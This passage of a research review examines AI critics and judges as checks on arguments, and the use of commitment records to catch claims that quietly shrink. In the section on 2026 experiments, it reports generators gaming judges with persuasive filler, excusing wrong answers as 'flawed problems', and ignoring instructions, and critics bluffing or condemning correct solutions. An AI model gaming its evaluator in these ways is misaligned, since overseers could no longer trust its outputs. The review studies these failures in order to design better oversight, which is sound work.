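Selection can make survivors more likely to be sound but less informative. Suppose half of a generator's drafts make the bold claim that all ten cases have some feature, which carries ten bits of content, and 30% of these drafts are sound. The other half claim only that most of the cases have the feature, which carries 1.4 bits, and 90% of these are sound. The critic again passes 80% of sound drafts and 10% of unsound ones.

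| | Bold drafts | Sound drafts | Average content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 50% | 60% | 5.7 bits |
| Survivors | 30% | 92% | 4.0 bits |

The surviving claims have about 30% less content on average than the drafts because modest claims pass more often, even though the critic made only its usual mistakes and nobody revised a claim. So even a generator that starts over each time can drift toward claims with little content, although each bold claim that survives is as trustworthy as before.

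Rewording a claim without changing its content has the opposite effect. A bold claim that passes within ten attempts still has ten bits of content, but the probability that it is sound is 0.40 instead of 0.77.

The two losses can also occur together. Suppose the argument for a bold claim depends on a doubtful premise, and after several rejections the generator changes "all" to "most" without touching the premise. If the new version passes by the tenth attempt and the judge doesn't know how many failed, the probability that the premise is true is still only 0.40. The claim now carries 1.4 bits instead of ten. The narrower claim might be true for some other reason, but the surviving argument gives us little reason to think so.

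## Experiments that optimize answers against critics

If a generator can learn what a fixed critic misses, an obvious remedy is to train the critic too. Several teams tested versions of this idea in 2026, using mathematics, programming and logic puzzles so that they could check whether the answers that survived the critic were right.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. They chose this setup because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

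They compared three ways of rewarding the generator:

| What earned a reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Convincing the judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Convincing the judge against a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Giving the correct answer | 77.3% |

The trained critic closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding persuasion and rewarding correct answers. That is only about two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one that rewarded correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they say this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

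The critic made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked, when it kept accuracy close to its best level. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the judge's reward kept rising. This would matter more in philosophy than the two-point difference at the peak, because nobody there could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training in time.

To find out whether the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

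(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 30% of claims are sound, for example, a judge that passes 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones scores 0.69. If it passed unsound claims as often as sound ones, it would score 0. The judge's score fell steadily in the runs without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in the runs with a trained critic.

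Without a critic, the generator learned to write passages that influenced the judge without helping to solve the problem. One habit of this kind appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The generator also sometimes declared the problem flawed, which is a way to excuse a wrong answer. When it faced a trained critic, it mostly avoided these habits, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called the problem flawed.

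These habits seem to spread easily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the generator's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each math problem requires its own skills. If so, a generator may learn to evade on every question from just a few where evasion works.

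Other remedies did not help. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the generator learned to exploit it even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Dividing an argument into small steps may therefore do little good by itself, although this version had no critic to attack the steps.

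Letting the generator reply to the critic made no difference with the ordinary judge, but it helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge lost accuracy fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the generator could also reply.

### Does the critic have to learn?

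In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried fixed critics. These did no better than no critic, so they concluded that training the critic along with the generator is essential. But Arcadia Alignment got nearly the opposite result with best-of-n selection.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 28 programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles that it usually got wrong or solved only part of the time. It also wrote critiques of its solutions and 20 rebuttals of each critique, producing about 52,500 texts for each question, at a cost of about $500. Weaker models acted as judges. The researchers could then compare the effect of showing the judge an ordinary critique with the effect of showing it the most damaging of ten.

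Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. An ordinary critique reversed this loss and improved the selection of proofs. A rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate. Choosing the most damaging critique did not measurably change overall accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

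This may be because best-of-n puts less pressure on the critic than training does. A draft can win only if it is among the n drawn, so selection can make any kind of answer at most n times as common. If one draft in 1,000 uses a certain trick, best-of-10 can raise its share to no more than 1%. Training can reward the trick each time it appears, until almost every answer uses it. Arcadia Alignment's generator may never have exploited the ordinary critic's blind spots enough for a better critic to help.

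Arcadia Alignment considers this explanation plausible, and in some of its tests accuracy was beginning to fall even with a critic. But on the programming problems, ten draws were enough to exploit the judge when it had no critic, so the pressure wasn't negligible. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because selecting critiques more strictly left fewer of them to base the estimates on and made those estimates noisier. The critics also had to write without private reasoning. They sometimes raised and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious. Selecting among such critiques may be a poor substitute for using a critic trained to reason before writing.

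Another explanation is that a critic doesn't need training if it is already much better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weak judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The judge saw the generator's answer and defense, either alone or with a response from a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It also shows how often judges that reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

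| Generator and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge's own checking, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of checking them. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depends on the instructions.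 With a simpler prompt, it fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the first pairing.

This may explain the disagreement about fixed critics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than Arcadia Alignment's judges, so even its ordinary critiques could give them new information. Kenton and colleagues' model began slightly worse at mathematics than its judge. A fixed critic of about that ability would have added little, while a trained critic kept improving because the same model also learned to solve the problems. This explanation holds only if the fixed critics in those preliminary runs were fairly weak, which is uncertain.

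We could separate the two explanations by training a generator against a fixed critic that is clearly better than the judge. If accuracy held up through a long training run, the critic's ability would be what matters. If accuracy rose and then fell, the generator would probably have learned what the critic misses, and only a critic that was also being trained could have kept up.

### Critics who are hard to answer

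A trained critic earns its reward by making the generator lose, whether or not its objections are correct. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the judge was biased toward length, so the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless someone restricts them, but recognize that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

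The critic's instructions made little difference. One version told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Sometimes it pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped, and sometimes it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. The rewards overrode instructions to the generator too. A generator told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and eventually did about as well as usual.

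With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often successfully. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, so the bluffing was not caused by an inability to recognize correct solutions. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic may therefore be able to tell whether a solution is right and still have difficulty convincing the judge.

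Another team saw more extreme behavior when it trained Qwen3-30B to play both roles on competition mathematics problems. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, usually as incomplete, even when nothing was missing. In a version with more turns, it saved its attack for the end, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the generator's accuracy still rose during training. These results come from a single set of runs. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model had already mastered most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited how long the model could reason.

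Unfair criticism can still improve the generator. Suppose a critic makes the judge reject half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers it would otherwise accept. If right answers were eight times as likely to pass as wrong ones, they still are, so the generator still does best by being right. The critic does much more harm to anyone who relies on the verdicts. In our example where 30% of claims are sound, the chance that a rejected claim is sound rises from 9% to 21%.

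An objection can therefore be immune to refutation in the same ways that a claim can. If a critic says that a solution "lacks rigor" but will not say which step needs more, nothing the generator adds can prove the critic wrong. A mathematician can at least check whether each step follows, but philosophers have no such procedure. A critic could tell a defender of the principle of alternate possibilities that their account of "could" is unclear, and repeat this after every clarification. The critic could make the same complaint about almost every important word in philosophy.

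A judge that counts such objections will also encourage bad revisions. The generator can't repair a fault that the critic hasn't identified, but it can add qualifications or claim less until the critic has less to object to. The judge should therefore ask the critic what would answer the objection, just as it asks the generator what would refute the claim. It should not count an objection as a defeat if no answer is possible.

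### Answers that cannot shrink

All these results come from tasks whose answers people can check, so whether they transfer to philosophy is untested. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

The tasks also ruled out most of the moves that philosophers use to escape refutation. Each math problem required one final answer, and the judge had to decide whether it was correct. A generator can't defend the number 12 by saying that the answer is usually about 12, or that "12" has more than one meaning. A program has to pass the same tests whatever its author says about it. The generator can still give a confusing explanation or blame the question, but it can't retreat to a weaker claim and receive full credit.

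The experiments show that a critic can make it harder for a generator to pass off a wrong answer as a right one. They don't show whether a critic would stop a generator from saying less, and it might even encourage the generator to do so. When Liao and colleagues had models criticize and revise their own paragraphs, some of the models withdrew many of their original claims after one round. A similar generator could become more accurate in philosophy just by avoiding interesting claims.

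To test this, researchers would need questions with known answers that a generator can answer with more or less commitment. Historical questions might work, since a generator could say that a treaty caused a war, that it contributed to the war, or that some historians have connected the two. The researchers could then measure how often the surviving claims were true and how informative they were. None of the training experiments described here measured informativeness.

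### Can models recognize a good objection?

A critic is useful in philosophy only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure this ability. It contains 951 objections to 442 short texts about ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Expert raters scored each objection from 0 to 1 on several features, including how central a point it attacks, how strongly it attacks that point, how much of it is correct, and how clear it is. They also gave it an overall score.

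One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Here are two of the objections:

- The first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave this a score of 0 or close to it, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes.
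- The second premise makes a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this a score of 1 or close to it.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad objection 0.9 and praised it for pointing out the hidden "ought". The mistake is easy to make because the objection sounds good and attacks the right part of the argument. A generator scored by this judge would lose to an objection that fails, and might then revise a premise that had nothing wrong with it.

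Cooper and colleagues mainly tested whether models could rank objections to the same text. If a model puts two objections in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the experts' scores for them, so confusing two objections of similar quality adds little error. In September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Stronger models generally did better, which suggests that the ability to judge arguments had improved along with other abilities.

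But extra reasoning hardly helped. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies had trained models to reason mostly on mathematics and code, and that this training did not carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, critics trained on mathematics may not be good at philosophy, though newer models may differ.

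The experts' scores are fairly reliable. One of the experts, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the objections. On a measure that combines several of the scores, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from hers by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. After several experts spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings of 52 objections, only three large disagreements remained. They could often agree on how strong an objection was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

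Most of the disagreements that were hard to resolve were about what a text or an objection meant. The raters sometimes could not agree on what the text's main conclusion was, or whether its author had already allowed for the objection. This is a serious problem when selecting arguments for surviving objections, because an author who leaves the main conclusion unclear can make experts disagree about whether an objection has refuted it, even if they would agree about a clearer version.

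### Training a better judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports an attempt to improve a judge with these ratings. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, to predict an expert's score for an objection without reasoning first. They gave partial credit for scores near the expert's, because the expert might be slightly wrong too.

Before training, the model often gave high scores to very bad objections. In one test set, it gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written objections that the expert had scored at 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally bad objections written by people. It may have scored fluent writing as if it were good reasoning, but the model-written objections were also partly selected for having fooled other AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly lenient toward counterexamples when Drucker and Mahowald used it as a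 judge.

After training, the model gave none of these bad objections such a high score. Its ranking error on new objections fell about halfway to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Training one version longer reduced its error further, from 0.076 to 0.053. The improvement remained when the objections were reworded, so the model had not just memorized the wording of bad objections. It could still have been relying on other superficial features that rewording doesn't change.

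The researchers had not yet used this judge to train a generator, and they expect that a generator would find many ways to exploit it. A judge's good score on a fixed set of objections offers little protection against this. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges on a fixed test narrowed greatly after they were trained on a reference judge's ratings, but generators still learned to exploit the non-reasoning judges. The conceptual judge also scores without reasoning. Its developers chose this because it is cheaper and gives the same score every time, but it may make the judge easier to exploit.

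The dataset contains texts and objections but not the author's revisions, so a judge trained on it learns to rate objections without ever comparing two versions of an argument. Even if the judge resisted exploitation, it might not detect that a generator had answered an objection by changing the claim.

### Choosing between research proposals

To automate alignment research, models would also have to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The proposals are for empirical projects, not philosophical arguments, but judging them raises a similar problem because nobody can look up which is better.

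The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first, when one expert preferred one proposal to another, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. The experts then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. For judgments they made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement with colleagues outside the pair rose to 68%. For the final test, the researchers kept 92 comparisons in which a confident expert had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other experts agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

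Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest public models, chose correctly 60% of the time. The other models ranged from about 41% to just over 50%, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 92 comparisons, each result has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI had apparently not produced this kind of judgment.

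Models did especially badly when the two proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A judge of arguments could make a similar mistake by rewarding a reply for addressing the objection directly, even if the reply gives up everything interesting in the original claim.

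Switching the order of the two proposals, which should not matter, also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the experts' choices, some models did better, but their explanations often relied on crude rules, such as favoring techniques a particular researcher liked. A generator trained to score well with such a judge could learn to mention those techniques without proposing better ideas.

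These results look worse than those for ranking objections, where stronger models had a clear advantage. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits Cooper and colleagues' view that assessing one argument in context is easier than reaching an overall verdict. The experts who rated objections also agreed with each other more readily than those who rated proposals. A model may therefore be able to tell that an objection fails but not whether the claim it targeted was worth defending.

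More time might have helped both the experts and the models. Each expert had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The reader also noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model that improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

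## Fixing claims in advance and recording every change

Even a judge that is good at assessing objections can miss a change in a claim if it doesn't know what the claim used to be. One remedy is to write the claim down before anyone attacks it and log every later change. This produces a commitment record, a dated list of what an arguer has claimed, how they defined their terms, and what would count against the claim. Philosophers of argument worked out rules for such lists decades ago, and scientists do something similar when they publish their research plans in advance.

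### Rules for taking things back

In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed studying arguments as games with rules. He called such a game a dialectical system and defined it as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements they have accepted so far. The list need not match the speaker's private beliefs, which makes it useful when the speaker is a language model whose beliefs nobody can inspect.

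In one of Hamblin's systems, a speaker committed to both a statement and its negation must drop one if the opponent demands it. But speakers may also withdraw anything else whenever they like, so an opponent can never rely on what they have said. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, looks for stricter rules. A person who never takes anything back, even when faced with a strong argument, is unreasonable, but nobody can build a case against someone who accepts a premise and then questions it again once they see where it leads.

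Krabbe's solution, which he developed with Douglas Walton, has different rules for different commitments:

- An assertion is a statement that the speaker must defend if challenged. The speaker may withdraw it without explaining why, but loses the argument it belonged to. If it was the speaker's main claim, they lose the dispute.
- A concession is a statement that the speaker only allows the other side to use. Speakers can withdraw some concessions freely, at least in a relaxed discussion. They need a reason to withdraw a presumption, such as trust in a source they usually rely on.
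- Some concessions are fixed for the whole discussion. Anyone who gives one up has ended this discussion and may start another.

In Krabbe's example, Peter says the good skating weather will last, because John told him it was in the almanac. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and cites weather reports instead. He also loses John's word as a reason, since it supported his claim only through the almanac. Chris Reed, who commented on the paper, pointed out that this rule should cover only reasons that depend on one another. If two reasons support a claim separately, a speaker can drop one and keep the other.

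Krabbe wants to make retraction "just a bit costly", and much of the burden comes from having to stay consistent. Suppose a defender of the principle of alternate possibilities dismisses Frankfurt's story about Jones on the grounds that nobody should trust their reactions to bizarre cases. The defender can't then use a bizarre case against a rival theory without taking that back. A judge with a list of the defender's commitments can notice the conflict even if the two remarks are fifty pages apart.

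### Questioning a copy

A list of statements is of little use if their meaning is unclear. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions. A simple example with prime numbers illustrates it. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits this into two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the critic attacks the first, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the critic attacks the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Both answers are right if "between" includes both ends, but then the debater has counted 5 twice.

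The critic could ask what "between" means, but the debater would choose whichever answer helped against the current attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the critic ask a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which does not know what the critic has attacked since. If the copy says "between 5 and 10" means more than 5 and at most 10, the critic can attack the second claim, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy and the debater disagree, the critic can show the judge both answers. A debater who refuses to say whether a statement is true should not be able to rely on it later.

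The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes. In an idealized mathematical model of debate, cross-examination greatly enlarges the range of problems that a judge with limited time can settle, from those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (the class PSPACE) to all those whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time (NEXP).

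Because people can't copy themselves, the researchers suggested pairing each debater with a teammate who waits outside and later answers from the debater's notes, but they had not tried this. A language model makes this much easier, since anyone can start a fresh copy and give it only the first part of the debate.

One weakness of the method is that a critic can ask something so obscure that two honest copies would answer differently. Barnes and Christiano also thought the game might have no stable solution, because debaters benefit from being unpredictable to their opponents while staying consistent with their own copies. In philosophy, even a fresh copy that has not seen the objection in this debate has probably read about Frankfurt's example in training, so unfamiliar cases are better for finding out what it means by "could".

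### A record for arguments

These ideas can be combined into a procedure that a judge could use:

1. Before any criticism, the arguer writes down the claim, defines the words it depends on, lists its defeaters and answers questions about a set of cases. The critic may ask for clearer definitions and suggest further cases.
2. After each objection, the arguer either defends the claim as it stands or changes it. Every change gets a date and a label.
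3. If the change is more than a clarification, the judge counts the old version as failed and tries all the earlier objections and cases on the new one.
4. At the end, the judge gives credit only for what the last version says.

The label for each change depends on how it affects the arguer's answers about cases. A clarification changes the wording but none of the answers. A restriction narrows the claim, so some cases no longer count against it. A redefinition keeps the claim's wording but changes the answers. In a withdrawal, the arguer gives up the claim. If the arguer adds something new, such as a general claim about responsibility for one's own character, it should have its own entry and defeaters.

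Suppose a defender registers the principle that a person is responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise, and defines "could have done otherwise" to mean that the circumstances did not guarantee what the person did. The debate might then go like this:

| Objection | Defender's reply | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a terrible threat to get Jones to do what he has already decided to do | Jones could have defied the threat | Clarification | Version 1 stands |
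| Black would have prevented any other decision | "Could have" means "would have, had he chosen to" | Redefinition | Version 1 fails |
| Black would have let Jones decide otherwise and then stopped him from acting on it | The principle covers only ordinary circumstances | Restriction | Version 2 fails |
| A guest chooses to stay at a party, unaware that the only door has jammed | The guest is responsible for deciding to stay, but not for staying | No change | Version 3 stands |

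The reply about the threat only clarifies the claim. A threat does not guarantee what Jones will do, so the registered definition already implied that he could have defied it. The reply about the guest disputes the case without changing the claim, which is fair unless the defender had earlier said that such a guest is responsible for staying.

Two versions of the principle failed, and the third has been tested against one new objection, but a judge who saw only the end of this exchange might think that the principle had survived four. The third version also has to be tested against the old cases, including some that were harmless before. J. L. Austin's golfer, who misses an easy putt that he is trying to hole, was no threat to version 1, because nothing guaranteed the miss. He does threaten version 3, because missing a putt is ordinary and choosing to hole it was not enough to make it go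 in. The judge should give no credit for a closing claim by the defender that nobody is responsible if determinism is true, since only version 1 implied it.

### Research plans in psychology

Many psychologists now commit themselves in advance by preregistering their studies, which means publishing a dated plan before they collect or see the data. Without such a plan, a researcher can look at the data before deciding which participants to exclude or which analysis to report, and this can make a chance result look like a discovery. When a large project repeated 100 psychology studies, 36 of the repeats had statistically significant results, compared with 97 of the originals.

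This works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did so for the first articles to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, published from 2015 to 2017. Of 38 plans, they had to set aside four because they could not tell which document was the final plan, and seven because the plans left out basic details. That left 27 studies:

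- Two followed their plans completely.
- One departed from its plan and disclosed every change.
- Twenty-four had at least one change that the paper did not fully disclose.

The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). The badge showed readers that a plan existed, but nobody at the journal had reviewed the plans.

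Most of this was probably not cheating. The psychologists' explanations included changes suggested by reviewers, typing mistakes, and details they thought too trivial to report. Disclosure can also be very easy. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they had planned to test 80 children and had accidentally recruited one too many.

A judge of arguments would also face two of the difficulties that Claesen and colleagues met. Researchers often changed their terms between plan and paper, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias", or from "located in the US" to "US citizen", and someone has to decide whether such a change matters. Vague plans also did better than precise ones, because the raters recorded no departure when in reasonable doubt. A plan that lists some possible predictors fits many analyses, just as a claim about what people "could" do fits many readings. A judge should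 therefore settle unclear points before the criticism starts, when the arguer does not yet know which reading will help.

Later studies found somewhat better results. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies preregistered from 2017 to 2020, 65% of which departed from their plans without disclosing it. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of its sample, either followed their plans or disclosed every change. The samples are small and from different fields, so they don't prove that the practice is improving.

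Some journals go further with registered reports, reviewing the plan before the study begins and promising to publish the results whatever they are. Researchers then gain much less by rescuing a failed hypothesis. Claesen and colleagues suspect that this works better than relying on researchers to disclose changes. A judge of arguments could borrow part of the idea by assessing how interesting and how open to refutation a claim is before the critic attacks it. An arguer who had already earned some credit for a bold claim would have less reason to disguise its failure.

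### Two theories of consciousness

Rival theorists can also commit themselves jointly through an adversarial collaboration, in which they agree in advance on an experiment and on what each possible result would mean. An ambitious recent example tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and locates consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain.

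*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan for an experiment two years before the results were published. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

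Both theories passed some tests and failed important ones. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the researchers found only the first. None of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although ten electrodes elsewhere did, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as a person saw the picture, but they synchronized only briefly.

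The advance agreement made these failures harder to explain away because the theorists had already said which predictions were critical and could not dismiss one as minor after it failed. When the planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the researchers tried another, which gave workspace theory some support. They labeled this unplanned analysis exploratory, so readers know to trust it less.

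But the agreement covered only part of each theory. Both have an abstract core that is difficult to test directly and a proposal about which brain areas are involved. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, theorists can respond to a failed prediction by changing the brain areas and keeping the core. Ferrante and colleagues also raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what we experience, since they could detect there whether a person was seeing a face or an object, but not which face or object. If workspace theorists accept this, a commitment record should list it as a restriction.

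The collaboration didn't force anyone to concede. Supporters of each theory gave their own interpretations of the results, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the theories in monkeys and mice. An advance agreement can therefore establish that a prediction failed without settling how much of the theory must be abandoned. We should expect even less agreement about what a failure means in philosophy, where arguments seldom make experimental predictions.

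### Language models that keep a record

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a system in which language models keep such a record while debating questions like whether free will exists. Each model maintains a numbered list of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and attaches a prediction to every claim. It can change the list only by adding an entry or editing an existing one. A model that loses an exchange must weaken at least one of its entries. No claim can be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on, so an attack on an assumption also affects every claim that depends on it.

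This is close to the record described above, but the scoring creates a problem. Each claim has a strength between 0 and 1. If a model has n claims that it has not retracted, the strength of its overall position is by default

(average strength of the claims) × n/(n + 1)

Suppose a model makes three claims with strengths of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Its position scores 0.7 × 3/4 = 0.525. If it retracts the weak claim, the score rises to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If it then adds a safe claim of strength 0.9, the score rises to 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. The formula has no term for content, so a model can raise its score by replacing a risky and interesting claim with one that nobody would dispute. The system also estimates how much a model would gain by retracting its weakest claim and includes the estimate in the model's instructions.

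The debates also show that a good record doesn't decide who wins. Giovannelli and Kent had one model argue as an empiricist and another as a believer in the supernatural, and ran ten debates with each kind of judge. The empiricist did better when the judge scored arguments by logic alone, or by logic and ethics together. The believer did better, with similar arguments, when the judge scored them only by duty-based ethics. All the models were copies of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The experiments varied the judge, the number of debaters and the topic, so they do not show whether keeping a record makes evasion rarer.

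### Timid claims and honest corrections

An arguer who knows somebody will log every retreat can start with a claim so weak that they never have to retreat from it, and the record will look perfect. If the judge deducts points for each change, an arguer who makes a bold claim and corrects it may score worse than one who never claimed much.

In the example of the ten cases, suppose an arguer claims that all ten have the feature, then corrects this to the other nine when the critic finds an exception. The corrected claim still gives about seven bits more information than claiming only "most" from the start. If both final claims are equally well supported, the judge should prefer the corrected one, but a penalty of more than about seven bits for the correction would reverse that preference.

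The judge should therefore use failed versions to assess how far to trust the final one, but should not penalize the arguer for correcting a mistake. As Krabbe says, a speaker who withdraws an assertion concedes to the opponent and no longer has to defend it. Similarly, researchers who preregister a study would make it worse if they kept following the plan after discovering a flaw in it. Arguers are at fault when they change a claim and hide the change, and penalizing them for this would give them a reason to report their own corrections.

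Recording claims doesn't ensure that an arguer starts with an interesting one. The judge can ask the arguer to register the strongest version they are willing to defend, and compare its content with that of rival answers to the same question. An arguer can also register a fallback in advance, such as "most" in case "all" fails. An arguer who uses the fallback should get only the smaller credit due to a weaker claim, but using it would not be a sign of evasion.

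Someone also has to classify the changes, which is difficult for both models and people. The models that tracked claims for Liao and colleagues often disagreed about which changes were retractions. Under that study's definitions, writing "on these benchmarks, our method outperforms" the others limits the claim to the tested settings, but adding that the broader claim remains unproven makes it a retraction. Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 assessments after hearing from the original researchers, and eight disagreements remained.

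It may help to have arguers label their own changes and let critics dispute the labels. The judge can then look for a case where the old and new versions of the claim differ. If the critic produces one, the change was more than a clarification, whatever the arguer called it. They may still disagree about whether it was a restriction or a retraction, but this matters less once they know which cases the arguer has given up.

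### Money in the bank

A record shows how often an arguer has amended a claim, but not when to stop allowing amendments. The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed an answer in 1990, building on Lakatos's view that scientists may protect a promising theory from apparent refutations. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a web page with excerpts from Meehl's essay, gives his central idea that a theory is not worth great trouble to defend unless it already has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record of success, and is not clearly degenerating.

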